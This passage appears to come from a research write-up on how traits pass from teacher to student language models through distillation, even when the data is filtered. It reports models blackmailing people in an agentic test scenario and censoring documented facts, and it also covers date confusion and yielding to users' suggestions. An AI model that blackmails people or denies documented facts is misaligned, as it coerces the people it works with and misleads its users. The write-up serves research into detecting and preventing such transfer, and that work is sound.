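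Blackmail was especially easy to pass on. Almost every partial swap affected it, including one that used Gemini's responses for just 89 prompts that either model had refused. The team suspects that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays roles, and that a student learns to blackmail by learning to play roles. If so, a developer searching the data for threats would miss the relevant examples, which are ordinary role-play.

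### Replication across model families

A July 2026 replication used open models and 20,000 of OLMo's prompts. Teachers and students came from different families, so hidden signals between copies of one model are an unlikely explanation. Two of its three tests used no written reasoning. In one of those two, Gemma 3 27B passed some of its negative emotion to a Qwen model even after a filter had removed every response with a trace of it. In the Gemini result, by contrast, the teacher hardly affected negative emotion.

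The other test without reasoning concerned censorship. Qwen3.5-9B denied about 44% of documented facts on topics such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. A small Llama model denied about 1% before training on Qwen's responses and about 35% afterwards, although a filter had removed everything flagged as related to sensitive Chinese topics, which was only 4 of the 20,000 prompts. Adding 660 prompts about China with an honest teacher's answers cut the rate to about 5%.

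Blackmail was the only test in which the models wrote out their reasoning, and it transferred least reliably. The teacher, Gemma 4 31B, blackmailed in nearly every run.

| Student | Blackmail after training |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before any chat training | 0% to 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | At most 3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super, a finished chat model | 26%, up from 5% |

The Llama student often wrote gibberish in the scenario, so it may have been too weak to show the trait. The Qwen student understood the scenario but mostly ignored the chance to blackmail anyone, so weakness doesn't explain its result. In Nemotron, deleting the 844 prompts related to role-play again made no difference, but replacing the responses to those prompts with another model's cut the rate from 26% to 9%.

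### How closely these traits resemble a response to a cue

Of these traits, date confusion is the closest to an unstated bias. It appears when the prompt contains a recent date, and whether students learned it depended on who wrote their training text. But a date can be relevant to a task, and the team detected the trait by reading the doubts the model expressed in its reasoning or answer, whereas an unstated bias would not be mentioned in either. Blackmail and censorship also depend on the situation, but they are behaviours that a reader can recognise in a single response. None of these experiments measured whether a student gives a suggested answer more often than it otherwise would.

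These comparisons suggest two options for a developer whose teacher model gives in to users' suggestions. The developer could delete the training samples whose prompts contain suggested answers, but the student might still learn to give in from the rest of the teacher's text. Keeping those prompts and taking the responses from a teacher that resists suggestions would also give the student examples of resisting them. Bias from answer order isn't confined to a subset of samples that could be replaced in this way, because every multiple-choice question lists its answers in some order.
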